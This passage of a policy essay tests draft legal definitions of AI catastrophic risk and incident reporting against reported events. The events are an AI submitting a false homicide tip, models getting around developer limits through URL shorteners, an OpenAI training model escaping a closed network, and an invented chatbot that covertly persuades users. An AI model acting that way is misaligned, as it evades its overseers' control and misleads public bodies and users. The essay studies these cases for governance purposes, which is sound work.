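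One of the forms was a false police tip. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, on a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Claude's instructions barred actions like logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

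In OpenAI's case, a model still in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access on September 20, and OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model had reached another company's chatbot. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had reduced its training systems' outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July attack showed the danger of relying on a sealed environment alone.

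In the cryptographic case, the model discovered a weakness rather than breaking into a system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The US government was considering HAWK as a standard. The research took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a key for HAWK's small version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though larger keys remain impractical to attack. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026).

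The last case is invented, because none of the real ones involves manipulation. Suppose a chatbot spends two months covertly arguing against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up.

### Applying the four definitions

The table gives one reading of whether an evaluator would have to examine the danger each event illustrates. The event itself need not have been catastrophic. The table assumes that the law covers the model and the developer. Each answer is based on the words in quotation marks.

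| Event | US state laws | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's four categories | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Out: "evading the control" | Unclear: "reliably direct" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Unclear: "risks" |
| Commands on a university server | Unclear: "cyberattack" | In: "reliably direct" | In: "loss of control" | Unclear: "risks" |
| URL shorteners | In: "evading the control" | In: "reliably direct" | In: "loss of control" | Unclear: "risks" |
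| OpenAI model's internet access | In: "evading the control" | In: "reliably direct" | In: "loss of control" | Unclear: "risks" |
| Attack on HAWK | Unclear: "no meaningful human oversight" | In: "cyber offence" | In: "cyberattacks" | Unclear: "risks" |
| Covert persuasion (invented) | Out: no listed cause | In: "harmful manipulation" | Out: no listed category | Unclear: "risks" |

The false tip is hard to classify. Claude broke no instruction and evaded nothing, so the state wording seems to exclude the tip. But the EU wording could include it, because a company that wanted examples of web tasks and got a false murder tip is arguably not directing its model reliably. Claude's use of URL shorteners was probably the mildest behavior in Anthropic's report, but it fits the state wording better than the university break-in does, because Claude was getting around limits that Anthropic itself had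 set.

Like HAWK, a related result in the same Anthropic post raises the question of what counts as oversight. Claude worked for three days on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and the researcher sent it only three substantive messages. One of them stopped Claude from switching to a different cipher. One reader could call that meaningful oversight, because a person chose the target and enforced the choice. Another could object that Claude produced several hundred million tokens, too many for anyone to follow as it worked. It is unclear here too whether the work counts as a "cyberattack", because cryptographers call any method that weakens a cipher an attack, even if nobody uses it against a real system.

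The EU Code covers the invented chatbot because every signatory has to assess harmful manipulation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. A developer with a five-point limit would fail on the first measurement and pass on the second. A definition that covers manipulation therefore has to specify when to measure it.

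SB 813's column has the same entry in every row because each evaluator decides what "risks" includes. Readers might well count every event as a risk. The term would then pass a test of whether readers agree, but an evaluator still wouldn't know what to leave out.

Coverage could change several answers. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so Haiku 4.5 may fall below the state computing threshold, in which case the state laws would not apply to the false tip, however they define harm. OpenAI's model was not yet in use by customers. In its Frontier Governance Framework, a public document about complying with SB 53 and the EU Code, OpenAI says that its risk process applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally" for risks from getting around oversight. The September event seems to fit, but OpenAI decides which internal cases to include. OpenAI says in its announcement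 that the framework also covers harmful manipulation, so a developer that sells in both the US and the EU may assess that risk even though the state laws leave it out.

### Which events a developer would have to report

The answers are very different for reporting. None of the events killed or injured anyone, so the state laws would probably not require a report of any of them. The OpenAI case could qualify only if the model had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and getting through a badly configured network is not obviously deception.

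The EU Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The university server and the OpenAI case might both meet that test, depending on what "serious" means. The other events probably don't meet it. Anthropic's categories and SB 813's "risks" describe what someone assesses, so they don't determine what a developer must report.

The OpenAI case therefore illustrates the reporting gap described earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of what their models did, but evaluators should not have to depend on companies choosing to publish them.

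### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and is not quoted from any law or bill. Its figures come from the state laws, and its hospital test comes from the EU's rules on industrial accidents.

1. **Severity.** "Severe harm" means that more than 50 people die or spend at least 24 hours in hospital, or that property damage, repairs and lost revenue exceed $1 billion. Incidents count together if they share a cause and happen within 12 months.
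2. **Listed risks.** The evaluator examines the risk that a covered model will (a) help someone make or release a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) enter or disrupt computer systems without the owner's permission, or help someone to do so; or (c) get around a technical limit that its developer or user has set, or continue after an order to stop.
3. **Causal link.** A risk counts if the model's capabilities or reach make severe harm materially more likely than it would be without any general-purpose AI model.
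4. **Exclusions.** Falls in share prices do not count. Nor does help that the public can already find elsewhere in the same assembled form.
5. **Evaluator's question.** For each risk, the evaluator states whether the test results reach the threshold that the agency has published, gives a range for the yearly probability of severe harm, and says whether the developer's evidence supports the developer's conclusion.
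6. **Additions.** The agency may add another route to severe harm for up to two years, after publishing its evidence and taking comments.
7. **Incident reports.** Within 72 hours of discovering the event, the developer tells the agency and the owner of any affected system if a covered model reached a network that its developer had closed to it, ran commands on another organization's system without permission, or sent false information to a public body during testing or internal use. The duty applies even if the event caused no harm.

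Paragraph 3 could have required a narrower causal link. A risk report from Anthropic on its summer 2025 models covered only threats "caused largely by model actions" and excluded those in which people who intend harm play a central role. That limit was reasonable for a report on sabotage by models, but in a law it would exclude harm by a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank. Paragraph 3 covers both harm from a model's own actions and harm by people who misuse it. It also compares the risk with that in a world without general-purpose AI, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

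The first draft of paragraph 7 covered any event in which a model "acted outside its instructions". It missed the false police tip because Claude's instructions allowed it to submit forms. Replacing "instructions" with "intentions" would have covered the tip, but only the developer knows what it intended. The second draft instead refers to "false information to a public body", which an outsider can check. It applies only to testing and internal use, so it excludes the ordinary mistakes that customers' agents make on tax forms and permit applications.

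| Event | Must the evaluator examine this risk? | Must the developer report this event? |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Out: no "technical limit" | In: "false information to a public body" |
| Commands on a university server | In: "without the owner's permission" | In: "ran commands" |
| URL shorteners | In: "technical limit" | Out: no network "closed to it" |
| OpenAI model's internet access | In: "technical limit" | In: "closed to it" |
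| Attack on HAWK | Unclear: "help someone to do so" | Out: Claude entered no one's system |
| Covert persuasion (invented) | Out: not listed | Out: not listed |

These answers are one person's reading of six cases, which is too little to count as a test, and other readers would probably disagree about some of them. Still, the clause handles two of the invented cases discussed earlier better than SB 53 does. The forty hospital break-ins share a cause and happen within six weeks, so their $1.2 billion in damage counts together. The 300 deaths from missed drug interactions over two years come to about 150 a year, which is enough for the agency to add that danger under paragraph 6 if it can also show the causal link.

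### What the clause still misses

The draft definition does not cover covert persuasion, and the agency could not easily add it, because a shift in opinion does not hospitalize anyone. Some legislators would accept this omission to avoid a fight over free speech. The definition also leaves out automated AI research, because it works better as a reason to test more often than as a harm.

The HAWK case shows a larger gap in the draft definition. If banks already used the broken scheme, the discovery could be more dangerous than anything else in the table. The developer would still have nothing to report, because the model would not have entered anyone's system. Anthropic itself asks how researchers should respond to such a discovery. A duty to tell the agency would help, but it would also create a government file of unrepaired weaknesses that attackers would want to steal.

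Under the 72-hour deadline, Anthropic would have had to tell the Philadelphia police by October 1 instead of October 7, which would have cut the wait only from 81 days to 75. The deadline runs from discovery, and most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. Shortening that part of the delay would require a separate duty to review the logs of automated tests within a fixed time.

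The clause also gives developers an incentive to set fewer limits on their models, because paragraphs 2(c) and 7 both depend partly on limits the developer chooses. A model could break out of OpenAI's training network only because OpenAI had closed it. A careless company that gave its models open internet access from the start would have no escape to report. To prevent this, the agency would have to set minimum limits for training and testing, and the evaluator would have to check that developers had them in place.
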